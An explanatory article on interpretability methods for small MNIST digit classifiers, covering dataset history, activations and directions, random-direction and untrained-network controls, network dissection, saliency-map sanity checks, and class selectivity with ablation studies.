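# Looking inside neural networks that read handwritten digits: interpretability methods on small MNIST classifiers

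## Handwritten digits, two kinds of network, and what can be measured inside them

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure changes the weights gradually until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

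Interpretability is the attempt to find out what a trained network has learned and why it produces its outputs. Some methods examine the weights. Others record the numbers inside the network while it processes an input, or remove a part and check what the network can no longer do. Researchers often try such methods first on networks that recognise handwritten digits, because these are small and quick to train. Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, says that a strong digit classifier takes a few dozen lines of code and less than a minute of training.

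### The MNIST dataset

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of single handwritten digits, 0 to 9, each labelled with its digit. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel is a whole number from 0 (blank background) to 255 (full ink). Researchers train a network on 60,000 of the images and test it on the other 10,000, so that the score reflects how well it reads images it was not trained on.

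The digits come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had released a training collection written by Census Bureau employees and a test collection written by high-school students. The students' digits were much harder to read, so results depended heavily on which collection a program trained on. To fix this, LeCun, Cortes and Burges mixed the collections, as they describe in *THE MNIST DATABASE*. They put 30,000 images from each in the training set and 5,000 from each in the test set, and made sure that no writer appeared in both sets. They also scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of mass in the middle of the larger grid. Centring matters for interpretability because a given pixel then covers roughly the same part of a digit across images.

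The exact procedure for building MNIST was later lost, along with 50,000 further test images. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed both in *Cold Case* and found that students wrote the first 5,001 test images and census staff the rest, the reverse of what the MNIST page states. Anyone who tests on only the first thousand images to save time is therefore using images from the harder half. A convolutional network that misread 0.82% of the official test images misread 1.08% of the recovered ones. Decades of tuning against the same 10,000 images seem to have raised the published scores a little, but the ranking of methods held up.

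The ten classes differ somewhat in size. The test set has 1,135 ones and 892 fives, so a program that always answered "1" would score 11.35%.

### From pixels to an answer

The simplest network in common use on MNIST is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, in which every neuron in a layer receives every number from the previous layer. Calvin University's teaching notebook *MNIST with PyTorch* builds one with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and ten outputs, which gives it about 102,000 adjustable numbers. An image passes through it in four steps.

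First the program lays the 28 rows of pixels end to end, which gives a list x of 784 numbers, and divides each by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. Next, each hidden neuron multiplies every pixel by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative total with zero. This last operation has the name ReLU (rectified linear unit). For the whole layer, with the weights in a table W and the biases in a list b:

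h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU(a) = max(0, a)

A neuron that depends on only three pixels might have weights 1.0, 0.5 and −2.0 and a bias of −0.3. On an image where those pixels are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the total is 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.8, and the neuron outputs 0.8. On an image where they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the total is −1.9 and the neuron outputs 0. It responds to ink on the first two pixels, provided the third is nearly blank.

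The third step produces ten scores, the logits, one for each digit. Each is again a weighted sum plus a constant, now over the hidden neurons and without ReLU:

z = Vh + c

The digit with the highest logit is the network's answer. Finally, a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉))

If the logit for 7 is 3, the logit for 1 is 1 and the other eight are 0, the probabilities are 65% for a 7, 9% for a 1 and about 3% for each other digit.

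Both kinds of network are trained the same way. For an image of the digit k, the program computes the loss, −log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability the network gives to k. The higher that probability, the smaller the loss. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. An untrained network spreads its probability about evenly over the ten digits, so the loss starts near log 10, or about 2.3.

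Without ReLU, the hidden layer would add no expressive power, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The network would be equivalent to a linear classifier, which computes ten logits directly from the pixels.

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, differs from an MLP in its early layers. A convolutional layer has a set of small filters, perhaps 5 by 5 pixels, instead of neurons with a separate weight for every pixel. It slides each filter across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The results form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. In one dimension, sliding the filter (−1, +1) along the pixels 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, where the 1 marks the change from blank to ink. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the output becomes 0, 0, 1. The same weights detect the edge in both places, whereas an MLP would have to learn each position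 separately. CNNs usually shrink the maps between layers by pooling, which keeps one number, such as the largest, from each small block. The last layer computes the logits as in an MLP.

Sharing weights also greatly reduces the number of weights a network needs. In *Half-Layered Neural Networks*, Alpaydin (2025) trained a CNN whose first layer has sixteen 5-by-5 filters and 416 adjustable numbers, including biases, compared with 25,120 in the 32-neuron hidden layer of his MLP. Interpretability researchers usually treat a CNN filter and its whole map as one neuron, and reduce the map to a single number by taking its mean or maximum.

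### Measurements on a hidden layer

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given image, such as the 0.8 above. Researchers can learn little from one activation, so they use the class-conditional mean activation, which for neuron i and digit k is the neuron's average activation over all images of k. If a neuron outputs 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6 on three images of a 7, its mean for 7 is 0.8. If it outputs 0, 0.2 and 0.1 on three images of a 1, its mean for 1 is 0.1. Researchers use these means to calculate class selectivity, a common score for how much more strongly a neuron responds to one digit than to the others.

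Single neurons can be the wrong place to look. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) traces the move beyond them to the possibility that a network spreads what it represents over many neurons at once. A toy layer with two neurons, A and B, shows how that can happen. Suppose that four images produce these activations:

| Image | A | B | A − B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
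| 4, thin pen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4, thick pen | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 9, thin pen | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 9, thick pen | 3 | 4 | −1 | 7 |

Neither neuron on its own separates the 4s from the 9s, because a thick 9 activates A more than a thin 4 does. The difference A − B separates them perfectly. A weighted combination of neurons like this one, with weights (1, −1), is called a direction. A single neuron is also a direction, with every weight but one set to zero.

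Several directions span a subspace, the set of all activation patterns made by adding multiples of them. In a layer of three neurons, the directions (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) span a plane. Any activation pattern splits into a part inside the plane and a part at right angles to it. For example, (2, 1, 5) splits into (0.5, −0.5, 5) and (1.5, 1.5, 0). Researchers can keep one part, discard the other and check whether the network still recognises the digit.

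Principal component analysis, or PCA, chooses directions automatically. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. Barez and colleagues cite its use on the hidden states of a small language network as early as 1991. In the table above, the first PCA direction is A + B, which accounts for 80% of the variance and tracks the thickness of the pen. The information about the digit is in the remaining 20%. PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, which may not match how much each direction matters for the answer.

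The confusion matrix describes errors at the output. It has a row for each true digit and a column for each answer, and each cell counts the images with that combination. If a network labels 12 of the 982 test images of a 4 as "9", the cell in row 4, column 9 holds 12. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, so accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the total number of images.

Ablation is the only measurement in this group that changes the network. The researcher fixes a neuron's activation at a constant, or sets its outgoing weights to zero, and runs the test images again. Suppose the neuron with activation 0.8 has a weight of 1.5 to the logit for 7 and zero to the other logits. It then contributes 1.2 of the 3 points in the logit for 7 in the softmax example. Fixing its activation at zero lowers that logit to 1.8 and the probability of a 7 from 65% to 36%, although 7 is still the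 network's answer. Fixing it at its average over all images, say 0.5, lowers the probability only to 54%. The result therefore depends on the replacement value and on whether the researcher reports probabilities or accuracy.

Small drops in accuracy can still be meaningful. An error rate of 1% on 10,000 images has an uncertainty of about 0.2 percentage points, but the network is tested on the same images before and after ablation, so one can count only the images on which the two versions differ. By the paired test that Yadav and Bottou describe, four extra errors are enough to call one classifier worse with 95% confidence, if it gains no correct answers. Someone who tests hundreds of neurons this way needs a stricter threshold, because a few would otherwise pass by chance.

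### Observing and intervening

All of these measurements except ablation are observations of a network running undisturbed. They can show that a neuron's activation correlates with a digit, but not that the network uses the neuron to recognise that digit. For example, a neuron could fire on every 7 but have outgoing weights of zero, so removing it would not change the network's output.

Such correlations arise especially easily on MNIST because individual pixels are already so informative. *Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021) reports the accuracy achieved with the single most useful pixel for each pair of digits. One pixel distinguished 0 from 1 with 99% accuracy, and even the hardest pair, 3 and 5, reached 76%. Any neuron with a large weight on the right pixel will tend to respond more strongly to some digits than others, whether or not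 training produced the weight for that purpose.

In his main experiment, Alpaydin gave hidden neurons fixed random incoming weights and trained only one scale and one offset per neuron, plus the output layer. With 2,048 such neurons, the network reached about 95.6% accuracy on the test set, close to the 96.0% of an MLP with 32 fully trained hidden neurons. So a layer can hold plenty of information about the digit even when training has hardly shaped what its neurons respond to. This is why careful studies include a random control, which repeats the same measurement on an untrained network or on random directions.

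The same caution applies to linear probes, which are classifiers that test what information can be read from a layer. Barez and colleagues note that probe studies from 2016 to 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, but that drawing conclusions from its presence still requires care.

Interventions can also mislead. If two neurons do the same job, removing either one may not hurt performance, and a researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that the network needs neither. Ablation can also put a layer into a state that no real image produces, and the damage is then partly due to that unusual state. A correlation that survives a random control, together with an ablation that harms recognition of the expected digit more than the others, is much stronger evidence than either result alone.

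### How easy the task is

A linear classifier has no hidden layer to interpret, but it can still classify most MNIST digits correctly. In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one linear classifier in the standard way and another with a loss meant to make the weights easier to read, and both reached about 92.5% accuracy. The MNIST page lists an error of 12% for a linear classifier from 1998, so better training alone accounts for several points. A network can also do well with little training data. The MLP in the Calvin University notebook was trained on 800 images and classified 89.5% of another 200 correctly.

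To find where the linear approach fails, Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, used an optimisation program to check every pair of digits for a weighted sum of pixels that puts all training images of one digit above a threshold and all images of the other below it. Such a sum exists for 38 of the 45 pairs, all except 2–3, 2–8, 3–5, 3–8, 4–9, 5–8 and 7–9. However, no digit can be perfectly separated in this way from the other nine together. The role of a hidden layer on MNIST is therefore fairly narrow, and much of it is separating a few pairs of similar-looking digits.

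The best accuracies on MNIST are close to 100%. The CNN LeNet-5 scores 99.20% in *Concurrent Training and Layer Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), and Hajnal gives 99.91% as the best published result, from a group of CNNs voting together. That is an error rate of 0.09%, lower than the estimated human rate of 0.2%.

### Fashion-MNIST, and whether easy data are a fair test

Han Xiao, then at the online clothing retailer Zalando, ran into this ceiling while testing an image-generating model. He recalled in *Fashion MNIST Year In Review* (2018) that on MNIST all the generated images looked equally good however complex the model was, so he gave the model pictures of clothes from the company's database instead. The result was Fashion-MNIST, which has the same image size, number of training and test images, and file format as MNIST, but contains ten kinds of clothing, such as trousers, coats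 and ankle boots, instead of digits. When Xiao announced the dataset in *Fashion-MNIST* (2017), he argued for switching because MNIST is too easy, researchers have overused it, and it does not represent modern computer vision.

One piece of his evidence was that a single pixel can distinguish most pairs of digits. The one-pixel experiment undercuts it, since one pixel reaches 90% accuracy on 33 pairs of clothing classes and on only 15 pairs of digits. Fashion-MNIST is nevertheless the harder dataset once a classifier has to choose among all ten classes, as Alpaydin's results for the same networks on both datasets show:

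| Network | Adjustable numbers | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 7,850 | 92.34% | 84.58% |
| MLP, 16 hidden neurons | 12,730 | 94.35% | 85.86% |
| MLP, 32 hidden neurons | 25,450 | 96.03% | 86.62% |
| CNN, two convolutional layers | 16,586 | 98.85% | 90.32% |

On MNIST the CNN eliminates 85% of the linear classifier's errors; on Fashion-MNIST it eliminates 37%.

Greydanus makes the general case for small datasets by comparing MNIST to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it breeds fast and costs little. Several standard techniques, including dropout and the Adam training algorithm, began as MNIST experiments and later worked at scale. Small MNIST networks have further advantages for interpretability research. A layer of 32 neurons has only 496 pairs, so a researcher can ablate every pair instead of picking promising ones. Training fifty networks from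 different random starting points takes an afternoon at most, so a researcher can check whether a finding comes from the task or is peculiar to one network. Because the input is a picture of a familiar object, people can judge whether a supposed stroke detector detects strokes.

Greydanus also criticizes MNIST because models that work very differently get similar scores on it. By his figures, linear classifiers score 94%, while MLPs and CNNs both score above 99%. On his replacement, a set of short one-dimensional signals called MNIST-1D, the same three models score 32%, 68% and 94%. *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (2026) also considers Fashion-MNIST too simple for evaluating deep networks. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that interpretability work confined to toy models and small fragments of larger ones may yield "cherry-picked"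 achievements.

The cherry-picking charge is easier to answer, because exhaustive tests and random controls take little compute at this size. The ease of the task is a deeper problem. A weighted sum of pixels gets 92% of the answers right, so a method that finds digit information in a hidden layer may have found only what was already plain in the image. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a large model. Xiao quotes a saying among practitioners about failure, "If it doesn't work on MNIST, it won't work at all". This mostly holds for interpretability too, except for methods designed to untangle many features packed into few neurons, because a network that only has to tell ten digits apart may have little for them to untangle.

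## Images that excite a neuron, compared with random controls

The most direct way to learn what a neuron responds to is to look at the images that activate it strongly. On MNIST, a researcher runs the 10,000 test images through the network, sorts them by the neuron's activation and looks at the top ten or so. If they all have a curved stroke at the bottom, the researcher concludes that the neuron detects such strokes.

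Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, pointed out some difficulties. There is no obvious number of images to keep, and it is hard to see by eye which part of each image matters to the neuron. Their alternative was to construct an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible:

x* = argmax aᵢ(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here aᵢ(x) is the total that neuron i computes from image x before ReLU or a similar function, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. If ‖x‖ were not fixed at some number ρ, one could usually raise the total indefinitely by scaling up the pixel values.

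The method for solving this is gradient ascent, starting from an image of random pixels. The program computes the gradient, a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, that give how fast the neuron's total rises as that pixel gets brighter. It moves the image a small step along the gradient, rescales it to the average norm of the training images, and repeats until the total hardly rises. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

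For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the optimal image is a scaled copy of the neuron's weights. The three-pixel neuron described earlier, with weights 1.0, 0.5 and −2.0, has the optimal image (0.44, 0.22, −0.87) when ρ = 1. Real images have no negative pixel values, but Erhan and colleagues allowed them because restricting pixels to the range from 0 to 1 gave worse pictures.

Deeper neurons have no such formula, and gradient ascent could end at a different picture from each starting point. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per neuron, on networks trained without labels on 2.5 million distorted MNIST digits. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same picture, even in the third hidden layer. They then fed each neuron's picture back into the network and found that it was mostly specific to that neuron.

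*Feature Visualization* (2017) argues that an optimised image can separate the features that drive a neuron from those that merely appear alongside them in real images. On networks for photographs, however, plain gradient ascent tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) cites unrecognisable images that networks assigned to an object class with 99.99% confidence. Researchers therefore penalise noise, shift the image slightly between steps, or restrict the search to realistic images. The more they constrain the image, the harder it is to tell which details come from the network and which from the constraints.

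### Top images for random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used real images and added a control. They trained a CNN on MNIST and found the test images that most activated single neurons of a hidden layer. Then they did the same for random directions in that layer. If φ(x) is the list of the layer's activations on image x, the two searches are:

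x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ for neuron i

x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), v⟩ for a random direction v

The brackets stand for a weighted sum of the activations, with all the weight on neuron i for eᵢ and random weights for v.

The paper shows the top images for four neurons and four random directions. One neuron's top images are 0s, 5s and 6s, and according to the caption, the neuron is sensitive to a round stroke at the bottom. Another neuron's are 2s and 6s with a straight diagonal stroke. But the images for random directions look just as orderly. One set consists of 2s with a loop at the lower left, and another of 2s and 3s with a round stroke at the upper right. Szegedy and colleagues got the same result with AlexNet, a larger CNN that classifies photographs.

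They concluded that single neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents, and that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole. This contradicted the common assumption at the time that training gives each neuron in the last hidden layers its own meaningful property.

The experiment is good evidence against the method of looking at top images but much weaker evidence about neurons, because top images can look orderly for reasons that have little to do with the direction a researcher picks.

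One reason is statistical. Let u₁, u₂, … be the PCA directions of the layer and λ₁, λ₂, … the variances of the activations along them. The variance along a direction v of length 1 is then

λ₁(v·u₁)² + λ₂(v·u₂)² + …

For a random direction v, the factors (v·uⱼ)² are all equal on average. So if three PCA directions out of 100 account for 70% of the layer's variance, they also account for about 70% of the variance along a typical random direction. Random directions therefore rank the images largely by the same few properties, which in a network trained on digits are closely related to the digit's shape. The top ten images are also the highest-scoring 0.1% of the test set. Images with similar activations get similar scores along any direction, so these ten will often be nearly identical, such as ten 2s by people with the same handwriting habits.

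The other reason is that the viewer names the common property after seeing the images. Ten 2s have many strokes in common, and the row doesn't show which of those strokes activates the neuron. Two of the paper's eight captions offer an alternative, such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", which makes a description much easier to satisfy. The viewer also doesn't see the other 9,990 images, where the same stroke may appear without activating the neuron.

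A better test would start with a fixed description and check it on images across the whole range of activations. It would cover many neurons and many random directions, and the judge would not know which were neurons and which were random directions. On MNIST it would also have to hold the digit constant, by comparing 2s that activate the neuron strongly with 2s that do not, because otherwise a judge could do well just by recognising a 2.

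In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on two CNNs for photographs, with 481 participants. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction, nine contrasting images, and two new ones. Participants had to choose which new image belonged with the strongly activating set, which is only possible if the set has a recognisable pattern that the new image shares. They also found a semantic confound in earlier versions of this task and added a control for it. Participants did better with directions that an algorithm had learned from the activations than with single neurons, especially in deeper layers. Single neurons are therefore not the best directions to look at in these networks, but this comparison doesn't show whether they are better than random ones.

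### Network dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, addressed that question directly by replacing the human viewer with a score. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The procedure for a neuron in a CNN has four steps:

1. Record the neuron's map on every image and find the threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
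2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the marked region and the labelled region, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them. Both counts run over the whole dataset.
4. If this ratio exceeds 0.04 for some concept, call the neuron a detector of its best-scoring concept.

The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If the neuron and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels meets it. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

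They applied this to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. When they replaced the neurons with 256 random directions at right angles to one another, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If meaningful directions were equally common everywhere in the space, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, the number should have stayed about the same.

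This rotation of the layer loses no information, because the next layer could undo it exactly. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the later layers on the rotated activations and got 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without rotation. The network can therefore work about as well with directions that match few human concepts.

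Zhou and colleagues also give an example of misleading top images. The top images for one random direction that responded to heads looked highly consistent, but the direction scored lower than the best single neuron over the whole dataset. *Feature Visualization* similarly reports, from experience with optimised images, that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

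The list of concepts is limited, so some random directions may detect things that nobody labelled. But this applies to neurons as well and cannot easily explain an 80% difference. Neurons are also plausibly special because ReLU acts on each one separately. The network can therefore switch off one neuron's response without affecting the others, which it cannot do for an arbitrary direction. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) gives a formal version of this argument.

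The reply may not apply to MNIST, because Bau and colleagues studied networks trained on photographs. They also found that batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, greatly reduced the number of detectors, so how well neurons line up with human concepts depends on how the network is trained. Repeating the test on digits would require labels for strokes and loops, and a comparison with random directions in the same layer.

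A high score also does not show that the network uses the neuron. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) checked this by removing neurons from a network that recognises places. When they removed one whose top images showed beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15 percentage points. Here the top images helped to predict which kind of place the network would become worse at recognising.

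### Saliency maps and untrained networks

Researchers compare neurons with random directions to test whether single neurons are special within a trained network. They can also repeat an analysis on an untrained network to test whether a finding depends on training. This second control is best known from work on saliency maps, which score every pixel of an image by its importance for one of the network's outputs, usually the logit of a class. People view the scores as a picture in which the important pixels stand out.

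The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. For the three-pixel neuron on the image (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), the gradient is (1.0, 0.5, −2.0) and gradient × input is (0.9, 0.4, −0.2). Gradient × input is zero on a blank pixel, whatever the weight.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a baseline x̄, usually a blank image, to the real image x:

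Eᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

where S is the logit. This too is zero wherever the image is blank. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer from the output back to the pixels, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. The result usually looks cleaner than the plain gradient. GradCAM adds up the maps of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that map, and keeps the positive part.

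In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether these pictures depend on what a network has learned. They used a CNN with 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, an MLP with 98.7%, the same two designs trained on Fashion-MNIST, and a large CNN for photographs.

For the weight test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until the whole network was random. At each stage they computed the map again and compared it with the original. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. If the map hardly changes, it cannot help anyone find a fault in the trained weights.

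The label test used a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. This network did no better than chance on the test set, because the shuffled labels had nothing to do with the images. A map that explains how a network recognises a 3 should look different for a network that never learned to recognise one.

| Map | Random weights | Random labels |
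|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| GradCAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input | Input still visible, but signs change | Input still visible, but signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Input still visible, but signs change | Input still visible, but signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still stands out |

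Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and GradCAM pass, and that guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM fail. They applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The maps from the trained network were virtually indistinguishable from those of a network with completely random weights.

They compare the failing maps to an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without any training. In a convolutional layer with random filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby positions have a positive total. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges show up without any learning. The explanation for gradient × input is even simpler, because multiplying a digit by random numbers still leaves a picture in the shape of the digit. This is especially misleading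 on MNIST because the background is exactly zero.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a workshop paper by Adebayo's group, reported that integrated gradients on MNIST barely changed when the group randomised the network's weights. The group had ranked the pixels by the absolute value of their scores in the trained and randomised networks, then correlated the two rankings. The first published objection, Sundararajan and Taly's *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), concerned this measure of similarity. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are blank, and integrated gradients gives all of them zero in both networks. Those ties alone push the correlation towards 1. Even for two lists of random positive numbers,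 the correlation exceeds 0.8 once half the entries are zero in both.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the blank pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, the value obtained by multiplying the image by two unrelated lists of random numbers. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero. So integrated gradients values do depend on the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports correlations both with and without signs, and its remaining objection is that someone looking at a picture without signs could still mistake a random network's map for a sensible explanation. Sundararajan and Taly agree that the display of these maps needs more work.

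In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, in which case the two maps should be similar. This is quite plausible, given that a classifier using Alpaydin's random hidden neurons reached 95.6% accuracy.

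To separate the two explanations, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST image. They trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit, and each reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps differed from that of a random network. The method's maps can therefore depend on the network's weights. But the earlier finding still holds for plain MNIST, where a guided backpropagation map that highlights the digit is almost no evidence of what the network has learned.

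Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that the weight test should not be used to rank methods. A map of pure noise would get an excellent score, because two noise maps never resemble each other. The test therefore favours the plain gradient, which is noisy in ReLU networks. They also tested maps by blurring parts of photographs and measuring how the network's output changed. Guided backpropagation identified the important parts considerably better than the gradient did, whereas the weight test ranks the gradient higher.

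They add that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If part of an image has no effect on the lower layers' output, it can't affect the network's output either, and an accurate map should still show it as unimportant. This is a good reason to expect some similarity in the early stages of the test, but it is less convincing for the last stage, when Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer and guided backpropagation still showed no change.

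The noise problem also affects saliency methods designed to pass sanity checks. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), gradient × input still displays a 3 for a network fitted to randomised MNIST data, while a modified map does not. Removing the 3 is an improvement if the network never learned to recognise it. But a map that discards information could also remove the 3, so the modified map also needs a test on a properly trained network, such as covering the pixels it marks as important.

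The control is useful well beyond saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper lists similar false findings from several methods, including sparse autoencoders, applied to untrained networks. It recommends treating the untrained network as a statistical null hypothesis. To do this, a researcher measures the effect in many random networks of the same design and checks whether the trained network's result falls outside their range. The paper describes this test as a minimum requirement, since a result can differ from chance and still have several incompatible explanations.

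To test whether a neuron in an MNIST network detects a lower curve, a researcher can score it on all the test images, score a few hundred random directions in the same layer, and repeat the search in a hundred untrained copies of the network. The researcher should compare the neuron with the best-scoring neuron from each untrained copy, because they also chose the original neuron for looking interesting.

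## Neurons that respond to one digit, and whether the network depends on them

A neuron that fires on nearly every 7 and seldom on other digits looks like a detector of 7s. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks perform badly without neurons like this. They scored neurons for how strongly they prefer one class, removed them, and measured how much worse the network became. They used an MLP with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, and CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

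### Class selectivity

The score is adapted from one that neuroscientists use for brain cells. It starts from the neuron's class-conditional mean activations:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's highest class mean and μ₂ is its mean over all the other classes. A neuron that averages 4 on images of 7s and 1 on images of the other digits has a selectivity of (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. Selectivity is 0 if the neuron has the same mean for every digit, and 1 if it is active for only one of them.

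Morcos and colleagues point out that neurons carrying information about several digits can have low selectivity. Suppose neuron A outputs 4 on every 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and nothing on the other digits, while neuron B outputs 4 on every 7 and nothing on the rest. B has a selectivity of 1. For A, μ₂ is 16/9, so its selectivity is only 0.38. Yet A is more useful for identifying the digit. If all digits are equally common, knowing whether A is on halves the possibilities, so the mutual information between A and the digit is 1 bit. For B it is only 0.47 bits, because B is usually off, which leaves nine possible digits. Morcos and colleagues repeated their tests with mutual information and got similar results.

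The index has other limitations. A neuron that fires on one 7 in a hundred and never on any other digit also scores 1. Adding 5 to every activation of the neuron with means 4 and 1 lowers its score from 0.6 to 0.2, although the next layer's biases could cancel the change. The formula also leaves out the neuron's outgoing weights, so only an ablation can show whether the neuron affects the network's answer.

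### Cumulative ablation and memorisation

To measure how much a network relies on single neurons in general, Morcos and colleagues used cumulative ablation. They fixed randomly chosen neurons at zero, one after another until none was left, and plotted accuracy against the share of neurons removed. They repeated this for ten random orders. The curve starts at the accuracy of the intact network and ends at chance, about 10% on MNIST.

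They expected the curve to fall sooner for a network that has memorised its training images. A network that has learned what a 3 looks like can use the same features for thousands of images, but one that has memorised arbitrary labels has to store information about each image. This takes up more of its capacity, so removing a random neuron is more likely to damage information the network uses.

To force memorisation, they shuffled some or all of the training labels. A network cannot generalise from random labels, so they measured accuracy on the training images, where every network started close to 100%. On MNIST, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after clearly fewer ablations than those trained on correct labels, although networks with a larger fraction of shuffled labels did not always lose it sooner. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also appeared on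 MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they added random noise to all neurons at once, which suggests that the fragility extends to directions other than single neurons.

Shuffled labels are an extreme case because the network can succeed only by memorising them, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 CNNs on CIFAR-10 with correct labels. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. However, they varied the learning rate (the size of the training steps) to get a spread of results, which weakens this evidence because the learning rate could affect both generalisation and robustness. On MNIST they followed one MLP through training and found that its robustness to ablation began to fall when its loss on test images started to diverge from its loss on training images. In that network, ablation on the training images alone would have been enough to detect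 when memorisation began.

Dropout discourages this reliance on single neurons by setting a random fraction of neurons to zero at each training step. A network can still memorise its training data by storing the same information in several neurons, and it needs only enough copies to survive the fraction that dropout removes. The MNIST results fit this explanation. Networks trained with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30% lost little training accuracy until the share of ablated neurons reached the fraction used in training, whether their labels were correct or shuffled. Beyond that point, the networks with shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster.

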